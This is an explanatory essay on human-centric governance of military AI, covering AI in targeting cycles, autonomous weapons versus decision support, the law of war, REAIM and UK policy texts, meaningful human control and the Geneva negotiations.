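# Human-centric governance of military AI: human agency over the use of force and the weighing of harms to those affected

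## How AI takes part in decisions to use force

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, for anything from repair schedules to weapons. In its *Frequently asked questions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, includes surveillance, intelligence analysis, logistics and cyber operations under the term. Much of this is office work. *Responsible by Design* (2025), by GC REAIM, a global commission that the Dutch foreign ministry set up, gives two examples: the British defence ministry uses AI to check applicants' medical records, and the US Army uses it to predict when equipment will wear out. The dispute is about uses that contribute to a use-of-force decision, meaning a decision to attack a person or object, including the choice and approval of the target.

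Governments and expert bodies say that AI involved in decisions to use force should be "human-centric". This means that people should keep real control over the use of force, and that whoever builds, buys or uses a system should consider its effects on everyone affected, including enemy fighters and civilians as well as the force's own soldiers. How to meet these requirements depends on which stage of planning or carrying out an attack the software is used in, and on what the people working with it still decide.

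Suppose a military system marks a house as a target, and an officer has one minute to approve or refuse the strike. A patrol from the officer's own side is waiting outside and is in danger if the house holds enemy fighters. The people inside do not know that software has classified them. Such a short deadline is plausible. A contributor to The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional writing, describes commanders who have ninety seconds to decide on AI-derived recommendations that they cannot fully audit but must answer for.

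### From data to attack

Armed forces describe targeting as a cycle, and the number of phases varies by doctrine. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several public doctrines into four phases: setting objectives, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing the result. In practice the phases overlap, and forces can return to earlier ones. Blanchard and Bruun judge that AI has so far had little to do with setting objectives, except indirectly through wargames. In the example of the house, AI's role begins with data.

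The US military first used AI on a large scale for surveillance. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Cameron Stanley, chief digital and AI officer of the US Department of War (the Pentagon), recalls intelligence analysts who spent sixteen-hour days looking for small anomalies in drone video (Stanley, 2026). Project Maven, which began in 2017, was meant to relieve those analysts with models that flagged objects of interest as they appeared. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines many kinds of intelligence on one screen and has more than 50,000 users.

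The next step is identification. Software can list possible targets by correlation. If a man's movements, calls and contacts resemble those of people already under suspicion, his name goes on the list. Any mistakes in those earlier suspicions carry over to the list. Recognising objects is simpler, but even there early results were poor. Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time in early tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snowfall, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). These figures are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the drop in snow is still relevant because armies can rarely choose conditions that match their training data.

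Someone should then check whether the house was listed correctly and who else is in it. AI can help with this too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool sold by Palantir, Target Workbench, with an option to scan reports and other unstructured data for signs of civilians near a target. The evidence is a company demonstration, which shows that the function exists but not whether it saves lives. Other software maps critical infrastructure to improve estimates of civilian damage, and one American start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps planners choose a munition.

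A check is most useful when it does not rely on the same data and the same kind of model as the original proposal. The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which three members of the US House introduced in July 2026, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets against a non-AI source (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). In the house case, this might mean asking the patrol what it can see.

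Before an officer approves a strike, software has already shaped what the officer sees and the pace of the decision. A tool that ranks targets, for example, also determines which ones get attention. With Habsora ("the Gospel"), which Israel has used in Gaza, people formally authorise each strike, but Blanchard and Bruun cite reports that the system is designed to recommend targets quickly, with little to slow the process between a recommendation and an attack.

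Stanley, presenting his own programme, told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. He said the systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but the same statement says that synchronising targeting across the region went from weeks to hours, so the seconds presumably refer to a smaller step. Just Security cites reports that US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what they could have processed before Maven. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. This pace raises the question of how much scrutiny each target got, although officers may have had longer than 86 seconds per target, since many people work in parallel and planners may have prepared targets long in advance.

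During an attack, software can track the target's position. An Israeli system known as "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses mobile phone location to alert operators when a chosen person arrives at a given place. If that place is his home, his family may well be there too when the alert comes. AI can also match available weapons to the target, and some weapons complete the attack on their own.

In the review after a strike, AI can help to estimate damage from images and compile after-action reports. What reviewers record informs later decisions. If they note that the strike destroyed the house but never establish who was in it, nobody learns whether the classification was right.

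A strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, early in Epic Fury suggests how an error can pass through all these steps. Local authorities put the dead at over 170, most of them students, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. Nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. The latest reporting cited by Just Security is that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. By mid-2026, the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation. The case is therefore weak evidence about AI, but better evidence that a strike can pass every formal stage on outdated data, a problem that faster processing does not fix.

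### Autonomous weapons and decision support

Two kinds of system are used in this process, and public debate often confuses them. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI. Some writers class landmines as autonomous weapons. Since the 1980s, more than forty states have deployed close-in weapon systems, ship-mounted guns that can detect and destroy incoming missiles by themselves. Israel's Harpy, a munition that loiters in the air until it finds a radar to destroy, is another example. A decision support system is software that gathers data, proposes targets or predicts effects, and leaves the final approval to a person.

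In practice, autonomous weapons and decision support software differ in what a person decides. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon approves a general description of targets in advance, such as "radars of this type, in this area, for the next two hours", and the weapon applies it to whatever its sensors detect. Someone who uses decision support software decides on a particular target, such as whether to attack a specific house now. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will therefore attack unless something prevents it, while the same mistake by decision support software leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

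That last safeguard can be weak. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its errors) can leave the user passively approving what the software proposes, which makes the software an autonomous weapon in practice. Some systems can also be switched between human and automatic firing. The American Patriot air defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator fires at the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. It therefore makes more sense to classify a particular use of a system than the hardware.

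Whether a system is classed as an autonomous weapon or as targeting software can affect whether it must undergo legal review. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges its parties to review whether new weapons are lawful. This duty clearly covers autonomous weapons, but whether it covers targeting software is unsettled. The ICRC argues that software which influences how forces use their weapons also needs a review. Dorsey and Bo (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that scholars have also paid less attention to targeting software. Yet armed forces now concentrate these systems in the planning and targeting that precede the use of force, according to the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026).

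Diplomatic forums are split in a similar way between autonomous weapons and military AI as a whole. In Geneva, an expert group under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons deals with autonomous weapons. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, cover military AI as a whole and have produced voluntary documents that around sixty states endorsed. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) found no binding international rules specific to military AI as of July 2025.

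### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the sequence in which a system detects, selects and attacks targets. A person is in the loop if the system cannot attack until that person approves. A person is on the loop if the system attacks on its own while that person watches and can stop it. If everyone is out of the loop, the system runs without supervision after someone activates it.

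These phrases describe a person's position at one moment, usually the last one before the weapon fires. They leave out what the person knew and whether refusing was a practical option. "In the loop" describes both the officer with one minute and a marked rectangle on a map and an officer with two hours, the raw video and a legal adviser.

Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer and former AI ethics chief, objects that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop". A loop drawn around the last seconds of a missile's flight contains nobody, while one drawn around the whole operation contains hundreds of people. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, quotes Chapa and goes further, arguing that a human is always in the loop because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. This is hard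 to fault as a statement about responsibility, but it is useless as a test of control because a minefield would pass. Deveraux would probably not mind, as he wants policy to stop fixating on the final moments and spell out what commanders must do before they activate anything.

Lawmakers still use the language of human control. The House bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses. Because the "or" makes these alternatives, on a plain reading a click within the minute would be enough. The bill's separate requirement for a non-AI source is more demanding for the commander. Just Security finds that nearly all the military AI bills before the Senate in mid-2026 contain some human-control requirement, but none defines meaningful human control comprehensively. It doubts that a person who approves only the final output, without looking at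 the data and assumptions behind it, exercises such control at all. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a hearing in Washington that September similarly said human approval may not be enough.

Nominal control is the usual name for the worry that a person formally decides but lacks the time, information or mental capacity to do so. Outsiders can rarely tell whether control has become nominal, and it is hard to establish even whether somebody approves every strike. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that he did not have that level of detail about American operations and was not looking for it.

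### The rules, and the people they bind

The law of war applies equally to attacks that involve AI. Its most basic rule for attackers is distinction. In the ICRC's summary, they may aim only at combatants, fighters, civilians directly participating in hostilities, and military objectives. An ordinary family home is none of these, though it can become a military objective if fighters use it as a firing position.

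Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. No formula defines "excessive", so an officer has to weigh the harm to people who may be in a house against the military value of hitting it. Software can estimate either side of the comparison, but those estimates don't determine whether the harm would be excessive.

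Precautions are the steps that an attacker must take to avoid or reduce civilian harm. The main text is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, Queguiner's primary source for an inventory of these duties. It requires "constant care" to spare civilians. According to ICRC's *Precautions in attack*, attackers must verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian losses down, and cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. They must also give advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it and, where they have a choice of objectives, choose the one that endangers civilians least. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but the ICRC lists the same duties as customary law, which does not depend on ratification.

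Article 57 places the heaviest duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". *Principle of precautions*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, also assigns duties to those who carry out the attack, and notes that the defending side must protect civilians under its own control. At a 2021 roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, a speaker argued that the duty to take precautions continues until the attack, and sometimes during it, and falls on whoever has the authority and practical ability to act. Some states have declared that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given rank, but the speaker saw no reason to read the treaty that way.

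These duties fall on people, and states accept that responsibility for legal judgements cannot pass to a machine. In the house case, the law therefore applies to the planners who put the house on a list as well as the officer who approves the strike. If the patrol reports a child at the window after the approval, the officer must reconsider the strike and cancel it if it would now be unlawful. If enemy fighters have moved in with a family, their side has failed in its own duties, but the attacker must still meet all of its duties.

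Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets and assessing civilian harm cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. The law requires feasible precautions, and when a patrol is already under fire, a minute may be all the time available. A commander who allowed only one minute per house in order to strike more houses in a day would find it much harder to argue that longer checks were not feasible.

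## What governments mean by human-centric military AI

The term "human-centric" comes from policy papers and summit declarations, not from the law of war. In these documents, governments and expert bodies set out how they want armed forces to build and use AI. The documents create no new legal duties between states, so their value depends on what their wording requires and who has agreed to it.

The oldest of the main texts is the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019), a position paper subtitled "A human-centred approach". The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) made human-centricity the first of Britain's five ethical principles for defence AI. At the Seoul summit, states endorsed a Blueprint for Action, REAIM (2024), which states that AI applications "should be ethical and human-centric". The global commission GC REAIM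 declared its commitment to "human-centric governance" in September 2025 and proposed three guiding principles. A third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced REAIM's Pathways to Action, which doesn't use the word "human-centric" but includes much of the idea.

| Text | Whose agency | Whose welfare | Backing and force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC paper, 2019 | Commanders and combatants | People affected by armed conflict | The ICRC's own position; binds no state |
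| UK Ministry of Defence policy, 2022 | People responsible for a system, under a separate principle | Personnel, civilians and targets | Ministry policy; leaves legal duties unchanged |
| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | Humans in general, including their control over the use of force | Mainly civilians | 63 states; voluntary |
| GC REAIM principles, 2025 | Developers, users and especially operators | Human life, now and in future generations | A chair and 17 commissioners; advisory |
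| REAIM Pathways, 2026 | Users of decision support and their chain of command | Personnel and civilians | 45 states by July 2026; voluntary |

### Whose welfare counts

The British principle is the most explicit about whose welfare counts. Under it, the impact of AI on humans "must be assessed and considered", whether good or bad, from a system's design to its retirement. The UK Ministry of Defence says it owes respect to its own personnel, civilians and "targets of military action". The principle applies to office software as well as weapons.

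Including targets is unusual. The deaths of enemy fighters in the house do not count as harm under the proportionality rule, and may be the advantage the attacker seeks. Under the British principle, somebody has to consider the effects on the fighters too. That would include asking whether the system can recognise that a fighter is wounded or trying to surrender.

It is less clear how much this protects enemy fighters. The ministry wants effects on humans to be "as positive as possible" and to put life and wellbeing first, "while taking account of military necessity". Military necessity permits the force needed for a legitimate military purpose, within the limits of the law. The policy does not explain what respect means for a person whom the ministry may lawfully kill. In practice, then, the human-centric principle mainly means that the ministry includes enemy fighters in its assessment.

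The ministry accepts that using a system "may be unethical" if the harm to people outweighs the benefits. It also sees a strong ethical case for AI that leads to a better outcome, and says elsewhere in the policy that not using AI might be unethical. So the principle can count in favour of a weapon as well as against it, depending on how one weighs harms against benefits, which the policy does not specify.

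The summit texts offer less on this point. In the Blueprint, states recognised that AI could help protect civilians and listed risks such as bias, escalation and an arms race, but they did not explain "human-centric". The Pathways open with the hope that AI, "when appropriately applied", can keep personnel out of danger and better protect civilians. Neither text names enemy fighters among the people whose welfare matters, though both call for compliance with the law of war, which protects fighters who are wounded or have surrendered.

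The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) focuses on the people affected. Its 2019 paper begins with the organisation's need to understand how new technologies affect people in armed conflict. The ICRC's mission is to protect the lives and dignity of victims, and unlike a defence ministry, it has no soldiers to protect or war to win. It is also more pessimistic than the summit states. In June 2026 it wrote that new military technologies, including AI, often increase the risks to civilians instead of making battlefields safer. That does not contradict the Pathways, since the states were describing what AI could do and the ICRC was describing what it has seen so far.

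### Whose agency counts

The British policy places human control under its second principle, Responsibility, rather than under human-centricity. That principle requires "clearly defined means" by which people exercise control over a system throughout its life. The ministry calls the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes essential, but lets the level of control vary.

For autonomous weapons, the ministry insists on "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean real-time supervision or limits that people set in advance. Its example of limits set in advance is a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than a human could react. A British system can therefore meet the ministry's standard without anyone approving individual shots.

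The Blueprint also separates the two ideas. One item in its list of six says that AI should be human-centric. Another calls for appropriate human involvement, including measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force", and a third rules out transferring responsibility to machines. On a natural reading, "human-centric" either means something other than control or is a general heading for the rest of the list, but the states did not specify which.

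GC REAIM treats human-centric governance largely as a matter of human agency. The first of its three guiding principles requires compliance with international law, guided by shared ethical principles, to preserve human life and peace. The other two concern the people who build and operate the systems. They require design and testing to safeguard human agency, human operators to keep "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions", and institutions to give people the training and tools to exercise "informed human agency".

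The commission's demand about operators could be unfair without the duty on institutions. The officer with one minute to decide would carry ultimate responsibility for a decision largely shaped by the people who designed the display and set the deadline. It is fair to hold the officer responsible only if the institution has also provided the means to exercise that responsibility.

The meaning of "human-centric" varies even within the commission's report. One recommendation calls for "human-centric training" for soldiers. In the foreword, the commission's chair, Byung-se Yun, uses "human-centric governance" for a roadmap of global safeguards, including red lines on AI in nuclear decisions. The roadmap is meant to ensure that AI serves humanity and not the reverse.

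The Pathways are more practical than the Blueprint, but their principles are less demanding. They emphasise that decision support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and list factors that should determine the degree of human involvement, including training and fatigue. They also recommend audit trails, incident reporting and digital forensics, which would help investigators reconstruct what the officer saw. But they drop the Blueprint's phrase about control over the use of force and the term "human-centric".

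The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) most clearly ties human agency to the welfare of those affected. In its summary, a "genuinely human-centred approach" goes together with preserving human control. Its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General applies this to targeting software. The ICRC accepts that well-designed tools may help reduce civilian harm if commanders use them to support their decisions and not to replace them. Deveraux's framework for the US Army also has "human-centric" in its title but is mostly about commanders' decisions.

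### Two senses, one house

These texts use "human-centric" in two senses, and a system can satisfy either without the other. The agency sense concerns the people who decide on the use of force, and the effects sense concerns everyone the system affects.

People can be harmed even when a human has real agency over the decision to strike. Suppose the officer deciding about the house has two hours, the raw video and a legal adviser, and can refuse without a penalty. The military may still have bought the software without asking how often it lists the wrong house, or how constant phone surveillance affects the neighbourhood that supplies its data. Even if the officer examines every proposal carefully, some errors may get through and harm the residents. An officer in full control can also order an unlawful strike knowing that a family is inside.

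Now suppose that the software checks each house for signs of civilians and blocks the strike if it detects any. Before deploying it, the force studied the effects on residents and patrols, and trials showed fewer deaths among both. The officer has one minute, cannot see how the software reached its result and cannot override a block. This system does well in the effects sense but fails in the agency sense, because the officer only confirms the software's result. If the software misidentifies a stack of mattresses as sleeping children and blocks a strike that would have saved the patrol, nobody there can correct the error.

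Whether the second system is acceptable depends on why human control matters. If it matters only because people catch mistakes, there is little reason to object to the system as long as its trial results hold up in combat. GC REAIM holds that the use of force also requires moral agency, the capacity to judge right and wrong in context and remain responsible for the choice, and that software cannot have this capacity. On that view, fewer deaths would not by themselves justify taking the decision away from people.

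The British policy contains both lines of thought. Its human-centricity principle seems to favour the second system, since the ministry sees a strong case for AI that produces a more ethical outcome. But the ministry also opposes any weapon that would operate without meaningful human involvement, because it believes using one could not satisfy the law of war or British values. It makes no exception for a weapon that saves lives on balance. How much human involvement would make the blocking software acceptable has to be judged case by case.

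### Who joined in 2026, and who stayed out

Support for the summit texts has fallen. According to GC REAIM, 58 states endorsed the Call to Action from the first summit in 2023, and 63 endorsed the Blueprint in 2024. The United States and China opted out in A Coruña, according to the Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), published in Dawn, and only 35 of the 85 states present signed on the day. Forty had signed by the time the Singaporean research school RSIS published *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) later that month.

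By July, 45 countries had endorsed REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), according to the Spanish foreign ministry's list. They include Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Pakistan and Ukraine, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel. The United States had endorsed both earlier texts, while China had endorsed only the first.

The absence of these states matters more than the total, because several of them already use AI in war. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) says the United States does so in Iran, where Israel also uses AI to select targets. The paper also cites a report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, which may be the first documented case of its kind in that war. Ukraine, which is also known for using military AI, has endorsed the Pathways, but the United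 States, Israel and Russia have not.

A government that declines to sign may still support human control. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. In comments carried by Reuters and Dawn, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries remain free. This explains why a state might not sign a text it agrees with. The explanation is less convincing when the text is voluntary and lets each state decide what human involvement is appropriate, because signing would restrict it very little.

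Other reasons came up in five regional consultations that the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, ran in 2025. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) reports that some states wanted these talks to take place inside the United Nations, while others had no national policy to judge the texts against. Several Latin American and Caribbean states disliked the Blueprint's reference to nuclear weapons because they feared it could legitimise such weapons. Many states that had refused to endorse the Blueprint kept coming to the consultations.

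The Blueprint called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the Pathways left that clause out. In their RSIS commentary, Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu find the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. This explanation is incomplete, since the United States, a nuclear-armed state, had endorsed the Blueprint with the clause in it.

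Harjani and Liu also compared the Pathways with the Global Commission's report. They found that the states had broadly taken up the report's three guiding principles but only two of its five core recommendations. The states left out the other three, which were a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. Each of these would have created a legal obligation or an institution that needed funding.

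Binding rules on autonomous weapons have also been slow to come. In November 2026 the ICRC (2026) regretted that a review conference in Geneva had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Days later the ICRC's president, Spoljaric (2026), addressed the UN Security Council in *ICRC president*, a speech headlined with the demand that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

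### Can a word this broad forbid anything?

A sceptic would say that governments like "human-centric" because it commits them to nothing. The British wording strongly supports this view. Effects need only be as positive "as possible" within the limits of military necessity, and harmful systems only "may" be unethical. A determined official could justify almost any useful weapon under these conditions. The policy is also meant to "enable – rather than constrain" the adoption of AI, and the ministry prefers exploring ambitious options to rejecting them at the design stage.

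The problem goes beyond Britain. GC REAIM concedes that the many published principles for military AI have overlapping names but differ in meaning and scope. In the consultations that Afina describes, some participants wanted a clearer account of which forms of human involvement are acceptable, necessary or unacceptable for a given application. States also disagreed about what "responsible" meant. Some wanted the talks to focus on preventing AI from creating more lethal capabilities, while others saw adopting AI, within the law, as the responsible course in modern war. "Human-centric" is just as open to interpretation. An army could apply the term to a faster targeting system by arguing that the system protects its soldiers.

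The British policy most firmly rejects weapons without context-appropriate human involvement. That rejection comes from the Ministry of Defence's position on control, while its human-centricity principle does not rule out any named class of system. The ministry consulted more than 100 experts over 18 months on its ethical principles, but its ethics advisory panel had no part in the policy on autonomous weapons.

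Defenders of the principle can reply that it is meant to make people assess and justify what they build, and that the British text uses "must" for the assessment. *Human Centricity for AI UK Defence*, a training tool made with the defence ministry's research laboratory Dstl, supports this reading. It treats the principle as a call for a cost-benefit analysis before developers build or deploy a system, with impact assessments for everyone affected, including adversaries, and "not just the operator". The suggested headings include physical safety, health, food and community life. Developers should also expect to monitor the system in case circumstances change or their assumptions prove wrong.

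On this reading, a team that deployed the house-classifying software without studying its effects on residents would have breached the principle, even if every strike so far had hit the right house. An assessor can check for this breach by finding out whether the study exists. The study would also record what the team expects before the officer's minute begins, including how often the software will mistake a family home for an enemy position. Investigators could later compare that figure with what happened.

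The reply is reasonably convincing for the British principle, at least as written. It is much less convincing for the Blueprint, in which states only "acknowledge" that AI should be human-centric, or for the Pathways, which invite states to "consider" assessing legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deployment. A government could consider an assessment, decide against it and still comply with the Pathways.

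Even the British duty leaves a good deal of discretion. The policy sets no level of harm at which a project must stop. The training tool is an aid to discussion and carries a disclaimer that it does not replace a formal ethical risk assessment. It also includes advice to developers to prioritise the needs of users. The user of targeting software is the officer, so a team that followed this advice too literally could design a very good interface and overlook the people a strike could harm.

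An assessment also needs evidence about past harm. In *Autonomous military targeting*, published by the British charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without these records, it is hard to know whether earlier estimates were right. The government still spoke of "safe, legal and ethical" military AI in an October 2026 answer to a member of parliament (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). It also plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, according to Cole and Wilkinson. They want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces put AI into use.

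## What meaningful human control requires

In 2013, years before summit texts called for human-centric AI, the British campaign group Article 36 brought a narrower standard for human agency into the debate, which it called "meaningful human control". The phrase means that people have real, not just formal, control over the use of force. Article 36 wanted the British government to guarantee such control over individual attacks.

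Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained meaningful human control in a briefing paper that Article 36 published in 2016. They began by assuming that almost everyone would reject both letting a machine apply force with no human control and having a person press a button whenever a computer prompts, without understanding what is going on. They argued that meaningful control requires predictable and reliable technology, accurate information about the situation, time for a person to judge and intervene, and somebody who answers for the result.

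The term "meaningful human control" was vague enough to attract wide support. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) finds that states generally agree human control is needed but haven't made clear how good that control must be. Bode adds that armed forces have been setting the standard in practice since the 1960s. Their air defence systems often give operators a couple of seconds to decide, and decades of use have made such limited control seem normal. A government can therefore endorse human control and cite its existing weapons as proof that it complies.

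Diplomats in Geneva have reworded the phrase several times. Article 36 (2024), commenting on a July 2024 draft, treated "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" as another way of saying meaningful human control. Later drafts had "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The text that states adopted in September 2026 has "control and human judgment".

### The responsibility gap

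One reason to insist on human control is that somebody should be answerable when a weapon kills the wrong people. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a learning machine causes harm and nobody could predict or control the machine well enough to deserve the blame. Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a house with only a family inside. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose the wrong target, and the more it learns after they release it, the less they can foresee what it will do. The officer who launched it did not choose the house. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow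 concludes that none of them can fairly be blamed, and that armies should therefore not use such weapons. He compares them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commander to control them but are not fully responsible for what they do.

The argument is weakest when applied to the officer. Someone who launches a weapon knowing that it picks the wrong target once in fifty attacks has chosen to run that risk, and we routinely blame people for reckless choices. Officers can be blamed in this way for many errors by present weapons, which search for fixed types of target and fail in ways that testing can reveal, but not for errors that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Ordinary weapons also produce unforeseeable errors, as when a shell malfunctions, and we call them accidents. The remaining worry is that AI will produce many more such accidents, in organisations where every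 person involved can blame someone else.

Governments disagree about whether existing law is sufficient. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chairs the Geneva expert group, told Reuters in March 2026 that some states see an accountability gap because the law of war binds states and individuals, not machines. Russia and the United States are among those that consider existing law sufficient, according to the Reuters report, which ThePrint carried.

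### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gives the most developed philosophical account of meaningful human control. It adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that a person controls an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that the person has made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory to people and machines acting together, and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

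One proposed condition for meaningful human control is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. One can test for tracking by asking what the system would do if the facts were different. If a strike would still go ahead with a child at the window, the system does not track its users' reason to spare the child, regardless of who pressed the button.

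The outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use. That person must understand what the system can do and what its use may lead to, and must also understand that others may justly hold them responsible for the outcome.

Neither condition requires final approval by a person. An officer could approve every strike and still lack control, because the software responds to phone records and the officer adds nothing in the minute available. A system that fires without approval could satisfy both conditions if it reliably held fire whenever its users would want it to and somebody competent took responsibility for it. Software that blocks a strike when it detects civilians tracks one important reason quite well, but it tracks others less well if it cannot take account of the danger to a patrol outside.

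The account also gives a practical answer to Sparrow. If nobody in the chain meets the tracing condition, the armed force has built the system wrongly and should not use it. Appointing an officer to take the blame would not satisfy the condition, which requires actual understanding.

Tracking is harder to apply. A commander, a government and the soldiers outside the house may have different reasons, and neither condition provides a way to rank them. No machine responds to every relevant reason, so somebody has to decide how much tracking is enough. I think tracking is more useful for asking which facts would make a system hold fire, and whether those are the right facts, than as a pass-or-fail test.

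### How people limit a weapon in practice

Engineers and commanders need a concrete account of human control. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, Vincent Boulanin and colleagues describe three sources of control: limits on the weapon, limits on its operating environment, and human supervision.

These limits matter because someone who approves only a general description of targets does not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike, as Article 36 points out. Limits reduce that uncertainty. Little can change before the strike if a weapon runs for ten minutes over a valley the officer has just watched, but if it runs for six hours over a whole district, the officer's knowledge will be out of date for most of that time.

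Limits on the type of target work in a similar way. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, from objects that are military only because of how someone uses them. Its example of the second kind is a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning but is carrying ordinary passengers again by the time of the strike. A tank rarely changes status like that, so restricting a weapon to tanks largely removes this kind of error, but it doesn't protect a family sheltering next to a tank.

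A human supervisor can respond to unplanned events if they see enough and can act in time. But a fast attack may leave no time, and an enemy may jam the radio link. Human control of weapons that operate too fast or too far away to supervise therefore depends almost entirely on the limits people set before launch.

### American judgment and Geneva control

The United States prefers the term "judgment" to "control". In 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, and Deveraux, writing in January 2026, lists revisions in 2017 and 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, this requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control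 of it.

The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development, and developers to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Systems must also be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", which would help with tracing. But Deveraux finds that the directive covers the development of these weapons much more fully than their use.

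A person can exercise good judgment in using a weapon without keeping control of it. A captain who launches a weapon with no radio link may have judged the situation very well, but cannot call the weapon back if a hospital ship sails into the area. The Geneva drafts called for both judgment and control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the Geneva talks then asked delegations in 2025 whether people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target. If they can, the Geneva formula is closer to the American one than its wording suggests.

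These drafts are known as the rolling text because the chair kept revising them between sessions from 2024 on. States had asked the expert group for "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. In September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, and a year later more than 70 were, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

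The 18 December 2025 version of CCW GGE (2025) describes human judgement and control as "needed to ensure" that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. This treats control as a means to lawful attacks, without relying on the Global Commission's view that the use of force requires moral agency.

The draft that went into the final session in 2026 put the requirement in paragraph 36. Bonnie Docherty listed its main measures in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026):

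- A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon, so that a human can assess whether its use meets legal obligations and ethical considerations.
- Users restrict such things as the scale of the operation, the types of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements.
- Only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters.
- People are able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

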